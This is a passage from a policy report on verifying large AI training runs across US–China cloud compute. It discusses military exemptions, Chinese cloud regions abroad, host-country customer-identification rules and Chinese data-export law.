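Other documented attempts to rent compute also look modest, or are hard to measure. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe a PLA unit that asked in July 2024 for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer whose owner could also supply Nvidia V100 or A100 accelerators. A core-hour normally means one hour on one core of an ordinary processor, so the request was for far less computing than 10 million accelerator-hours. Most of the requests they found were for chips to install on site, and only "several" were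 for cloud compute. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI Chips Sought by Chinese Labs With Ties to Military* reports that some military-linked universities tried to rent H200 computing power, starting in June 2025. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese bodies that sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries.

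Purchases are better documented, and many are small. The American research group C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, and that most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. These ties can be remote. For example, C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists networking equipment for a medical AI platform at Peking University, which it describes as having "indirect ties" to the defence industry.

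In by far the largest contract in WireScreen's records, the National University of Defense Technology, a military university under US export restrictions since 2015, ordered a cluster of 474 nodes for about $55 million. If each node has eight H100-class accelerators, a common arrangement, the cluster could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 76 days. With older A100s, it would need about eight months. The university owns these machines, so the standard would apply to them only if it covered internal use.

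A tender shows only what a unit wanted to buy. WireScreen says the PLA has been "acquiring" the chips, but it also reports failed tenders and supply shortages. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* more cautiously describes the same records as attempts to obtain chips. The records could also understate what the PLA has acquired, because the most sensitive contracts are unlikely to be public.

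McFaul and Bresnick reviewed PLA requests for systems built on finished models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other commercial developers, for tasks that include translation, cyberattack training and control of groups of unmanned vehicles. As far as they know, commercial developers, not the government, train China's most capable models. If that is right, a standard with a military exemption would still require records of most of the training runs behind the models the PLA uses, unless those developers could claim the exemption too.

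### The providers on the Pentagon's list

The US government considers some of the companies that would have to identify customers and file reports in China to be military companies themselves. Congress requires the Pentagon to publish a yearly list of such companies, known as the 1260H list after a section of the 2021 defence act. The June 2026 version has 188 entries (Tang, 2026, *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*). The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives the grounds for each entry. Many of these grounds refer to MIIT or to SASAC, the commission that manages the central government's stakes in large companies.

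| Company | Grounds in the June 2026 notice | The company's position |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Indirect affiliation with SASAC; affiliation with MIIT | Denies any military ties and is suing to get off the list |
| Baidu | Indirect affiliation with SASAC; affiliation with MIIT | Rejects the listing |
| Tencent | Indirect affiliation with the PLA | Has sought removal since it joined the list in 2025 |
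| Huawei | Indirect affiliation with SASAC; direct affiliation with MIIT | Has long denied that the military controls it |

On 26 October a federal judge stopped the government from denying Pentagon contracts to companies because they do business with Alibaba's lobbyists. Alibaba, which sued in June, stays on the Pentagon's list while its case continues, according to *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* (Baptista and Chen, 2026). Alibaba says it builds its products for retail, logistics and business technology. It told the state-run Global Times that it was not part of any military-civil fusion strategy, and Baidu said there was "no credible justification" for its own listing (*Alibaba, Baidu reject 'baseless' Pentagon list of military-related firms*, 2026). The line on Tencent comes from a news report, *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and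 BYD, three of China's biggest firms*.

None of the four entries mentions selling compute to the armed forces. Affiliation with MIIT is weak evidence that a cloud company does military work, because MIIT licenses every cloud company in China. The Pentagon may have better classified evidence, but the courts have begun to ask for more evidence. In August, an appeals court told a lower court to reconsider the listing of the drone maker DJI, after finding merit in DJI's argument that the unclassified record did not support one of the Pentagon's conclusions. That month, another court temporarily blocked the listing of the biotechnology company WuXi AppTec.

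The listing restricts Pentagon contracts and, from 2027, Pentagon purchases of the companies' products through third parties, but it imposes no formal sanctions. It adds little to the November 2026 rule, which applies whether or not a Chinese company is on the list. But it would make a common standard harder to defend in Washington, because Congress would ask why the United States should trust a training-run report from a company that the Pentagon calls military. A standard that excluded listed providers would leave out China's largest cloud providers. It would be better to ignore whether a provider is listed and check, for each contract, whether the customer is military.

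### The exemptions governments already have

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company runs them. It still covers systems that also have a civilian use. The exclusion refers to AI systems, so it is less clear how it affects the 10²⁵ FLOP notification requirement, which applies to models. The developer of a model trained only for an army would probably not have to notify anyway, since nobody would offer the model on the European market.

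China's Data Security Law and Cybersecurity Law leave the protection of military data and networks to the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, and a separate law governs state secrets. MIIT could order Paratera to identify its customers and report their largest jobs, but it couldn't write the rules for the army's own networks. Officials could also classify the record of an army contract as secret. The Commission would have to agree to any promise China made about military compute.

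American rules barely need a military exemption because neither the 2024 proposal nor the November rule covers American customers such as the Pentagon. Washington would want Beijing to accept a standard that covers domestic customers, but a Chinese negotiator would point out that such a standard would also apply to the Pentagon's suppliers for the first time.

### Three designs and one shared cluster

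Suppose a cluster in Chengdu has 10,000 H100-class accelerators. For 90 days, a university uses 6,000 of them to train one model, and an army laboratory uses 4,000 to train another. On the same assumptions as before, the university's run takes about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the army's about 1.2 × 10²⁵, both above the EU threshold.

If military customers are fully exempt, the operator reports the university's run and omits the army's. An outsider who knows the cluster's size can see that 4,000 accelerators are unaccounted for, but cannot tell whether the army is using them, they are idle, or a commercial developer is secretly training on them.

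The Chengdu university's training run might also go unreported. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which MIIT oversees, won 33 of the contracts that McFaul and colleagues counted, including one worth almost $700,000 to design and verify "a certain model algorithm". If the university in Chengdu were training its model under a similar contract, it could claim that the work was military. The EU's word "exclusively" would help, because a model with any civilian use would have to be reported. But a commercial developer could still ask a friendly army unit to sign the rental contract, and an operator with no duty to identify military customers would have no reason to ask questions.

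A standard could instead let operators withhold the customer's name but require them to report the capacity. The operator would identify the army laboratory like any other customer and keep the file. Its report would show 4,000 accelerators in use for 90 days by a "state customer, name withheld". Chinese officials similarly conceal the names of some purchasers in procurement data. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* notes that a concealed name generally indicates a sensitive, state-controlled organisation.

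The advantage is that the entries for a cluster have to add up to its capacity. A commercial developer could still use the label to hide its work, but if every developer did so, the withheld share of China's compute would grow and the other side could ask why. The two sides could also agree on a ceiling for that share. The withheld share would give only an upper limit on training, since 4,000 accelerators might be running one large job or several hundred small ones.

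Both armed forces would dislike this design because it would reveal to a rival how much compute they use and where. Reporting a single national total would hide the location, but then nobody abroad could check the entries for Chengdu against the size of the cluster there. More fundamentally, IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* argues that outsiders cannot feasibly control who uses chips in China or for what. This objection applies less to a count of capacity than to a promise about use, but the count still depends on an operator in China telling the truth.

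The remaining design applies the standard only to facilities that a government declares civilian. It has a precedent in China's 1988 safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The nuclear non-proliferation treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to put all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, but does not require this of the five recognised nuclear powers. Under its voluntary offer, China gives the agency a list of civilian facilities, the agency chooses which of them to inspect, and China can take a facility off the list. The agency has inspected only a handful.

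Under this design, Beijing would probably leave the Chengdu cluster off its list. That would hide both the university's run and the army's, which total 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Beijing could declare the cluster if the army laboratory moved out first, but that would end the kind of sharing that fusion policy encourages. Paratera would face the same choice at every centre where it runs a military job.

The nuclear comparison also makes the design look better than it is. Inspectors can measure the uranium that enters and leaves a declared plant, but a developer can move a computing job from a declared data centre to an undeclared one in minutes. A compute standard is supposed to reveal large training runs wherever they take place, whereas the voluntary offers were never meant to reveal the nuclear powers' weapons programmes.

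The United States' voluntary-offer agreement has a better default, because it covers all American nuclear facilities unless the government excludes them for direct national-security significance. A compute standard could likewise cover every large data centre on MIIT's register of computing centres, or on the American equivalent, unless the government excluded it. Each government would publish how much capacity it had excluded. Beijing could still exclude the Chengdu cluster, but doing so would increase its published figure.

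### The same test for American defence clouds

The Pentagon relies on commercial clouds more openly than the PLA does. In December 2022 it awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle a joint contract worth up to $9 billion for cloud services at every level of classification. If Beijing applied the Pentagon's reasoning about Chinese companies, it could label all four as "American military companies", and the contract would be much stronger evidence for that label than an affiliation with a ministry.

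Much of the secret American work runs in separate data centres that ordinary customers cannot use. A standard limited to declared civilian facilities would therefore require little change from Washington, which could declare its commercial sites and leave out the secret ones. China would have to exclude or reorganise shared clusters like the one in Chengdu, so Beijing would probably see the standard as tailored to American practice.

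The United States has mixed clusters too. Amazon and Microsoft run government clouds in which less sensitive defence work shares a region with work for civilian agencies and contractors. If a defence contractor trained a large model there, a full exemption would raise the same question as in Chengdu about whether the contractor is a civilian developer or part of the military. If only names were withheld, Amazon would report the capacity without naming the contractor. For a secret site, even the capacity could show roughly how much computing an intelligence agency does, so the agency would almost certainly object.

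Under a workable compromise, operators of shared facilities would count military use without naming the customer, whether in Chengdu or in an American government cloud. Governments could exclude sites that serve only the armed forces or intelligence services, provided they published one yearly total for the excluded capacity. The PLA's own clusters and the Pentagon's secret regions would stay equally hidden, and a commercial developer in either country would find it hard to pass as military without adding to a total that the other side can see. Neither government could verify the other's total from the reports alone.

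## Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent cloud regions abroad

Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent rent out compute in at least 20 countries besides China. Governments there can already make demands on the companies' local subsidiaries without a treaty or Beijing's approval. But few of the companies' cloud regions in these countries seem to offer the chips needed for a very large training run. Chinese developers that want such chips abroad have often rented them from other companies' data centres, and the November 2026 rule now restricts those rentals.

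### Where the regions are

A cloud region is a group of data centres in one area, usually divided into zones with separate power supplies. Alibaba Cloud's *Regions and zones* lists 16 regions in 14 foreign countries, and Tencent Cloud lists 13 foreign cities. Huawei Cloud's *Select a Geolocation* names 11 places abroad, and Techzine's *Huawei Cloud gets third Availability Zone in Ireland* adds a twelfth. Huawei Cloud's *Global Layout* gives only a combined count of home and foreign regions.

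| Company | All regions | Outside mainland China and Hong Kong | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 32 | 16 regions | Singapore, Malaysia (two), Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand, Japan, South Korea, the United States (two), Germany, the UK, France, the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Mexico |
| Tencent | 25 | 13 cities | Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Japan (two), South Korea, the United States (two), Germany, Saudi Arabia, Brazil, Mexico |
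| Huawei | 34 | At least 13 regions | Singapore, Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, Egypt, South Africa, Ireland, Brazil, Chile, Mexico (two) |

All three also have a region in Hong Kong. The table leaves it out because US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster notes.

Malaysia is becoming a centre for Chinese cloud companies abroad. Alibaba Cloud opened a region in Johor in 2026, giving it five data centres in the country, its largest presence in Southeast Asia. Tencent Cloud (2026) announced a Johor region in August.

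Many customers of these regions have Chinese parent companies. KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud sees itself as global backbone for China's tech expansion* describes a network built partly for Chinese companies expanding abroad. A Chinese owner in a customer's file is therefore not a warning sign.

### Which regions have advanced chips

Alibaba rents out servers for training large models in "select regions", some of them outside mainland China, but customers have to ask a sales representative. Alibaba Cloud's *GPU-accelerated compute-optimized instance families* does not name the regions or the chip. The memory figures it lists match those of Nvidia's H20, which Nvidia weakened to meet US export rules for China. *Alibaba Cloud*, an independent review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, found that the company's H100 and B200 servers were not readily available for testing in most public regions.

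Tencent's list is clearer, though older. In August 2025, Tencent Cloud's *Computing Instance* listed Nvidia's A100 only in four mainland cities. The best training chip it listed abroad, in Singapore, Silicon Valley and Frankfurt, was the V100, which dates from 2017. A V100 does about an eighth as many operations per second as an H200, so the Shenzhen company would need roughly 16,000 V100s to replace its 2,000 accelerators.

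Huawei makes its own accelerators and has begun to sell AI computing abroad. The Singapore business of iFLYTEK, a Chinese speech-recognition company, trained a language model on Huawei's cloud for 60 days without interruption, according to Malaysian Business' *Huawei Cloud MaaS grand launch across Asia Pacific*. The article doesn't give the number or type of chips, so the size of the run is unknown.

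Price lists also leave out the compute these companies keep for themselves or lease privately. Chinese-owned companies have needed a licence for advanced chips abroad since 2023, but Quartz (2026) reports one supply-chain source's estimate that hundreds of thousands of chips had reached them anyway in about a year. BIS's guidance of May 2026 did not require data centres to switch these chips off. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that genuine operators could, until further notice, keep using chips they already had. If the estimate is even roughly right, Chinese companies have far more compute abroad than their public regions suggest.

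### What host countries ask about customers

India has the most complete rule. In April 2022 its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, ordered data centres and cloud providers to record each customer's validated name, address and telephone number, the dates of the rental, the network addresses used, the purpose, and the customer's "ownership pattern". Providers must keep this information for five years after the customer leaves, and system logs for 180 days within India's jurisdiction. The order applies to both Indian and foreign customers.

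This goes further than the 2024 American proposal on retention and purpose, but probably not on ownership. CERT-In's guidance appears to require information only on what kind of organisation the customer is and who manages it, which would not reveal the Shenzhen founder's arrangement with her brother.

The evidence on compliance in India is mostly about companies that left. Several VPN services, including ExpressVPN and NordVPN, removed their Indian servers to avoid keeping records of their users. Alibaba Cloud marked its Mumbai region as closing down in 2024. Nothing indicates that the customer rule was the reason, and relations between India and China were poor anyway. Neither Alibaba nor Tencent now lists a region in India, so the strictest host rule applies to little Chinese cloud business.

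The places where the Chinese clouds are growing ask for less:

- Singapore has extended its cybersecurity law to large cloud and data-centre providers, but the aim is to prevent outages and attacks, and the law doesn't make them identify every customer. Singapore companies must, however, record who controls them and file this in a government register that the public cannot see. The authorities can therefore look up the owners of a local customer even if the cloud never asked.
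- Malaysia has required cloud providers to hold a licence since 2022. Since July 2025 it has also required a permit for sending advanced American AI chips out of the country. Neither measure requires a provider to find out who rents the chips that stay.
- Indonesia makes online services, including clouds, register with the government and give officials access to data for supervision and law enforcement. In 2022 it briefly blocked PayPal, Yahoo and the games shop Steam for failing to register, so it does enforce the first part.
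- The European Union regulates the security of cloud providers but has no general duty to verify who rents a server.

Alibaba says its new data centres follow local rules on cybersecurity and data governance, but there appears to be no public audit of how well Alibaba, Huawei or Tencent identifies its cloud customers abroad. A host country that wanted to know would have to inspect a sample of customer files.

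### Alibaba's regions in the United States

Alibaba has two American regions, in Silicon Valley and Virginia. In January 2022, the Biden administration was reviewing how the company stored American clients' data, including personal information and intellectual property, according to Reuters' *US examining Alibaba's cloud business unit for national security risks*. Alibaba still lists both regions.

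Washington has other ways to restrict Chinese cloud providers. The Commerce Department can regulate technology services with links to rival countries, and the Justice Department limits those countries' access to large collections of Americans' sensitive data. The Justice Department's rules can affect cloud services, according to Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026). A hospital group, for example, would have to be very careful about putting patient records on Alibaba's servers in Virginia.

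These measures protect American customers' data but do not help identify who is training a model. The 2024 proposal would have done more, because its definition of an American provider seems to include a foreign company's US subsidiary. Alibaba's American business would have had to identify its foreign customers, including Chinese ones, and report their largest training runs to the Commerce Department.

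Export controls are also less restrictive in the United States than in Singapore. Tan explains that a sale to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the buyer has a foreign parent. The United States may therefore be the only place where a Chinese cloud could buy the best chips without an export licence. Nothing in Tencent's 2025 list indicates that it had done so. Tan suspects that Chinese companies prefer to rent in third countries because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily in the United States.

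### Chinese companies as customers of foreign data centres

The largest documented rentals are in data centres that Chinese clouds do not own. Tan, citing the Wall Street Journal, says INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre to train AI for finance and science. Blackwell is the generation after the H100. In December 2025 Tencent reached a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for 15,000 B200s, a Blackwell chip.

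The table assumes that every chip performs like a B200, at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers, and runs at 40% utilisation. It also assumes that each customer can use all its chips together, which may not be true of Tencent's.

| | INF Tech in Indonesia | Tencent in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | About 2,300 | 15,000 |
| Total TPP | 83 million | 540 million |
| Multiple of the 12 million TPP limit | 7 | 45 |
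| FLOP in 90 days | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.05 × 10²⁶ |
| Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | 56 days | 9 days |

Tan considers INF Tech's chips enough to adapt a leading model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That seems too dismissive, because in 90 days the chips could do about four times the computing that Scher and colleagues estimate for DeepSeek-R1, and exceed the EU's threshold. Tencent's chips could exceed even the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in Biden's revoked order.

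The November rule affects both rentals because both customers are Chinese and far above the limit. Data centres already serving them have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The Indonesian operator also needs a licence for any new advanced chips, whoever rents them, because Indonesia is one of the five countries where this is required. Japan is not one of them, so the Japanese provider can still buy chips for other customers without a licence, as long as it doesn't plan to use them for Tencent.

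Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026). Alibaba warned that its data-centre plans abroad could suffer. Chan also cites an October estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could account for about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. The estimate predates the rule, so the share may turn out much smaller.

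Alibaba has rented abroad too. The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported, from two people with direct knowledge, that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. One of Alibaba's arrangements has since become public in some detail. Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*, describes corporate records that Bloomberg found:

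1. In July 2023 somebody set up Apex Enterprise Solutions, now an Alibaba subsidiary, in Singapore.
2. In January 2024 Apex signed a service agreement with Megaspeed, a Singapore compute company. A person close to Alibaba said the deal was for renting AI compute to Alibaba.
3. In June 2024 Apex paid Megaspeed up to nearly $474 million in advance, and Megaspeed offered shares in its Malaysian unit as security.
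4. Within a week, Megaspeed began to import Nvidia chips.

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department put Apex, Megaspeed and five related companies on the Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a licence to receive American technology. It cited a significant risk that they would divert chips to unauthorised users. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted chips and that it will fight the listing, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Commerce's specific findings about Apex are not public.

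The case is a useful test of a customer standard whether or not diversion occurred. A check of Apex's name and registration number would have found a genuine Singapore company. Alibaba would have appeared in the customer record only if Apex had been asked about its ultimate parent. The size of the deposit would have been another warning sign, because Apex was less than a year old.

### When a host government asks for a customer's file

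Suppose the Shenzhen company sets up a subsidiary in Singapore, which rents 2,000 accelerators from a Chinese cloud provider's subsidiary there. A year later, the Singapore police investigate whether somebody lied to a supplier about where servers would go. They order the cloud provider's subsidiary to produce the customer's contract, invoices and ownership details.

The cloud's subsidiary is a Singapore company, so under Singapore law police can order it to produce documents they need for a criminal investigation. Having a parent in Hangzhou does not excuse a company from complying. The customer cannot veto the order, and the Shenzhen parent is not a party to the customer's contract.

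The cloud's parent could still try to stop the handover. Its legal position depends largely on where the file is stored. China forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign police without approval, but that ban does not on its face cover a file kept only in Singapore. If the Singapore subsidiary uses a central customer database in Hangzhou, the parent can cut off its access and cite Chinese law. The police could then prosecute the subsidiary but would have no practical way to compel the parent. A host country can reduce this risk by requiring a copy of the file on its own territory, much as India does with logs. Beijing might still informally pressure the parent, and the subsidiary's directors would then have to disobey one of the two governments.

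In Frankfurt, the provider would have a formal way to object to an order for customer data. Since August 2026, prosecutors in most EU countries have been able to order a cloud company that serves the EU to produce customer data for a criminal case, wherever it stores the data. The company normally has ten days to comply. If it objects that complying would break another country's law and the prosecutor insists, a court decides and can uphold the order despite the conflict. The company cannot object merely because the data is in China.

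Beijing might also ask a cloud provider's Chinese parent company for the file of a German customer in Frankfurt. Under EU privacy law, a foreign court's order is not sufficient grounds for sending personal data abroad unless an international agreement supports it, so the German subsidiary could refuse to send the names and addresses of the customer's owners. Huawei promises never to move customers' data between regions without their authorisation, but this promise seems to concern what customers store on the cloud and may not cover the account records that a government would want.

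Like an American warrant, the Singapore order depends on prior suspicion. If the Shenzhen company had trained a large model without lying to anyone, the police would probably have had no grounds for an order, and the cloud provider would have had no duty to report the run. The provider's file on the customer might also contain little information, since Singapore does not require the provider to ask about the customer's parent company.

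Another dispute would begin if Washington asked Singapore for a copy of the file. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed on site and interviewed its chief executive. That cooperation gives Beijing reason to assume that American investigators may eventually read a file held in Singapore.

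### Could a first trial take place abroad?

A host country could test a common standard without asking China to change any law. Malaysia looks like the best candidate. It already licenses cloud providers, so it could attach the standard's duties to those licenses. Alibaba and Tencent both have cloud regions there, and Tan counts more than $21 billion of investment by American cloud companies in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand.

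Malaysia would require every large compute provider, whether Chinese, American or local, to identify its customers and their ultimate parents, keep those records in the country, and report large training runs to a Malaysian authority. The duties would also have to cover independent data centres and providers' own training. A trial limited to Alibaba's and Tencent's public cloud regions would miss rentals like INF Tech's and Apex's, where most of the advanced chips seem to be.

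The November rule would distort the trial's results because it lets a Chinese customer without a licence rent at most 12 million TPP of controlled chips from one data centre or linked group. That is enough for about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, so with a reporting threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the authority might receive no reports about lawful Chinese rentals. Malaysia could set the trial's threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP to get some practice with reports. Customers might do larger runs in regions with Huawei's accelerators, although BIS warned in 2025 that using Huawei's AI chips could breach American export rules.

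The rule would also give a company in Apex's position a reason to hide its parent company, unless BIS treated participation in the trial as grounds for licensing Malaysian data centres.

Malaysia would have its own reasons to take part, because the rule threatens countries that tolerate evasion. But customer checks cost money, and Tan warns that they could push data centres towards Chinese chips and that Southeast Asian governments resent American rules on their soil. A Malaysian rule would avoid some of the resentment but not the cost. Singapore borders the Malaysian state of Johor and is a short ferry ride from Indonesia's Batam island, so providers could easily move to whichever country required the fewest checks. The three governments would do better to adopt the same duties together.

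Beijing has called the November rule "economic coercion", according to Chan, and might suspect that the trial was a way of enforcing that rule. It would have less to object to if the host country kept customers' names to itself and the two powers saw only how many large customers had a Chinese, American or other parent and how many training runs passed the threshold. Alibaba and Tencent could follow such a rule as they follow other local law. Their compliance in Johor would test the forms, thresholds and ownership checks, but even if Beijing allowed it, it could still forbid a data centre in Guizhou to send the same information abroad.

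## Whether compute records may leave China

Most of a single customer's compute record could probably leave China today without official approval. According to the University of Hong Kong's summary of the CAC's guidance, the export restrictions cover only personal information and important data. Names and identity numbers are personal information. Chinese authorities do not appear to have classed chip counts or rental hours as important data, but the official criteria would give them grounds to do so, especially for records that cover many customers.

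Suppose the Shenzhen company rents its 2,000 accelerators directly from an operator in Guizhou, and the operator's compliance officer wants to send the rental record to a private auditor in Singapore. The record lists the company's name, a contact person, the number of chips, the hours, the location, the power draw and the stated purpose. Letting the auditor read the file over the internet also counts as an export, even if the file stays on a server in Guizhou. Separate bans apply if the recipient is a foreign authority.

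The officer first separates the personal information, which is anything about an identified or identifiable person. This includes the contact person's name, telephone number and email address, and would include the names of the legal representative and the beneficial owners if the record listed them. The company's name and credit code are not personal information, and neither are the other fields, which describe machines and a business. The officer must then check whether any fields are important data, which is much harder.

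### What China counts as important data

The Cybersecurity Law, adopted in 2016, referred to important data, and the Data Security Law of 2021 made it part of a wider grading system, but neither law defines it. Under Article 21 of the Data Security Law, the state grades data by its importance to the economy and society, and by the harm that would follow if it were leaked, altered or misused. A later State Council regulation defines important data. *Part 2—Q&A on China's Data Export Security Management Policies* is a translation of CAC answers from April 2025 by SESEC, a European standards project. It gives the definition as data on particular fields, groups or regions, or data with a certain level of detail and volume, that could directly endanger the country's security, economy or social stability, or people's health and safety, if leaked or tampered with.

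A company must pass a CAC security assessment before it exports any amount of important data. Holders of important data must also assess their risks periodically and report the results, under detailed rules that took effect on 20 August 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *China's Final Data Security Risk Assessment Rules*. If MIIT classed compute records as important data, providers would therefore have to carry out and report these risk assessments even if they never sent a record abroad.

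A national standard, GB/T 43697-2024, has set out how to grade data since October 2024. Under the grading table in CISTEC's Japanese translation of the standard (2024), data is important if a leak could directly cause even ordinary harm to national security, or serious harm to the economy, social order or the public interest. Data that could harm only a company or an individual is general data, the lowest grade, however serious the harm. A stricter grade than important data, core data, covers the gravest risks to the state.

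An annex lists factors that can make data important. Five of them could apply to compute records:

- system configurations, network layouts, maintenance records or audit logs that an attacker could use against critical information infrastructure, meaning networks and systems whose failure would seriously harm the country
- lists of sensitive customers, such as government bodies and defence companies, that could help an attacker
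- unpublished statistics and key companies' trade secrets that reflect the state of the economy or affect industrial competitiveness
- data on trade in special items, or on the deployment and use of special equipment, that others could use to impose discriminatory restrictions on China
- data that could affect the security of AI

In *Guidelines on data classification and important data identification adopted*, the law firm Linklaters notes that the last of these was missing from a version that leaked a year earlier. The firm links the addition to China's first rules on generative AI, which had taken effect in the meantime.

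Each sector's regulator can add its own catalogue. Cloud computing is a telecommunications service in China, and the national standard *GB/T 42447-2023* (2023) counts users' identity information as telecommunications data, so the Guizhou operator's customer file falls under MIIT. The ministry's guideline for identifying important data in telecommunications, YD/T 3867-2024, has been in force since October 2024. The 2021 version applied to basic telecommunications companies, which run the networks, but the current version's title refers to the whole sector. MIIT consulted on further revisions until 18 November 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Closed consultation on revised MIIT's guidelines for identifying important data*.

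The compliance officer does not have to rely only on their own judgment about whether data is important. Under provisions the CAC issued in March 2024 to make data exports easier, a company need not declare data as important for an export assessment unless the responsible department or region has notified the company that the data is important or has published that classification. Huld, in *China Releases Technical Standards Guiding the Classification of "Important" Data*, explains that data will not count as important unless a regulator has explicitly identified it as such.

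This safe harbour is the main reason the Guizhou operator could send its chip counts to Singapore today. But the operator must still grade its data. The CAC's answers of April 2025 still refer companies to the national standard, and companies in MIIT's sectors must file a catalogue of the important data they hold. If the operator lists its usage records there and MIIT accepts the entry, MIIT has in effect told the operator that the records are important. An official can also notify the operator of this later. The operator would then have two months to apply for an assessment, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *China's CAC Answers Questions on Cross-Border Data Transfer in April and May* (2025), but it could not take back the records it had already sent.

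### Do usage records qualify?

The first argument against treating a customer's usage record as important data is based on the grading table. If the Shenzhen company's record leaked, its competitors might learn how much it spends on compute and its client in Beijing might be annoyed, which are both losses to companies. Under the standard, data affecting only one organisation is also generally not important. The record contains much less technical detail than the system configurations and audit logs mentioned in the annex, and an attacker would learn very little from knowing that a customer rented 2,000 chips for 90 days.

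The Chinese authorities have also let a good deal of similar information become public. The national total of 1.59 million P and Hohhot's capacity of more than 125,000 P are both published, and companies advertise how many accelerators they have.

However, Beijing has already classed similar records from electric-car charging as important data. The city's free-trade zone publishes a negative list, which names the data that companies registered there may export only through one of the official procedures. The 2024 list includes data on how an area's charging network is operating. This covers the location of charging points, whether they are in use, billing and payment information, and statistics on the cars they charge. A compute provider's records would be similar, but about accelerators instead of charging points.

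The comparison is limited because the item appears under the car industry, so it doesn't apply to compute, and because it concerns a network the public relies on to get around. A later version of Beijing's list also narrows the item to data covering more than a certain share of a region's network. Still, the list shows that Chinese officials can regard ordinary bills as important data once there are enough of them.

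The factor about discriminatory restrictions gives Beijing a stronger argument. The standard does not define "special equipment", but advanced accelerators are a plausible example. A record that gives the model, number and location of American chips in a Chinese data centre could help Washington find out who supplied them and stop the next delivery. After the November 2026 rule and the listing of Apex, a Chinese official could make this argument from a fairly plain reading of the text. The argument applies even to a single small customer if the chips reached China illegally. It is weaker for Huawei's chips, although a record of those could still reveal how far Chinese companies depend on a supplier that the United States is trying to hold back.

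The amended Cybersecurity Law gives some further reason for caution. Since January 2026 it has included an article committing the state to build up computing infrastructure and strengthen AI safety supervision, according to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*. Compute is therefore a national priority, though that doesn't mean every compute invoice is a matter of national security.

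An ordinary customer's record appears to be general data under the current rules, but a detailed record of restricted American chips may not be. The safe harbour allows the operator to export both for now. A careful compliance officer would still ask MIIT before sending the chip record, because the safe harbour removes the duty to declare the data but does not guarantee that officials will approve of what the company did.

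### One customer's bill and a national total

The Shenzhen company's cluster is only about 0.13% of China's total AI compute, but a file covering every large customer in China could show which companies train models, how much compute each uses, and which depend on imported chips. Huld notes that the standard requires companies to consider the effect of combining data from several fields or regions, and to grade data by the highest level of harm that any factor could cause. A hundred records can therefore be important data together even if none is on its own.

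A provider's report to a foreign auditor would fall between the two, and could be handled with a cut-off like the one in Beijing's list. Suppose, for illustration, that MIIT set the cut-off at 10% of a city's compute, which in Hohhot would be 12,500 P. The Shenzhen company's cluster of about 2,000 P would be well below it, but a report covering seven customers of that size would exceed it.

Totals are not always more sensitive than individual records, though. The annex refers to *unpublished* statistics, so anyone can quote the published national total abroad. A yearly count of Chinese training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, without names, would be a new statistic and might need clearance, but the government could remove that need by publishing the count in China first. Conversely, even a single bill may be sensitive, depending on the customer. If the customer were Tencent instead of a start-up, the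 record might contain a key company's trade secrets. If it were an army laboratory, its name would belong on a list of sensitive customers, and the whole record might be a state secret.

### Choosing the export route

Once the officer has sorted the fields, the procedure depends on the number of people in the record and the status of the exporter. The figures below come from the March 2024 provisions and still applied in 2026. Han Kun's *春和景明，波澜不惊* (2024) analyses these provisions. Companies count everyone whose data they have exported since 1 January of the current year, counting each person once.

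| Data exported | Ordinary company | Operator of critical information infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Neither personal nor important | No export procedure | No export procedure |
| Fewer than 100,000 people, no sensitive information | Exempt | Security assessment |
| 100,000 to just under 1 million people, no sensitive information | Standard contract or certification | Security assessment |
| At least 1 million people, no sensitive information | Security assessment | Security assessment |
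| Sensitive information on fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification | Security assessment |
| Sensitive information on at least 10,000 people | Security assessment | Security assessment |
| Any important data | Security assessment | Security assessment |

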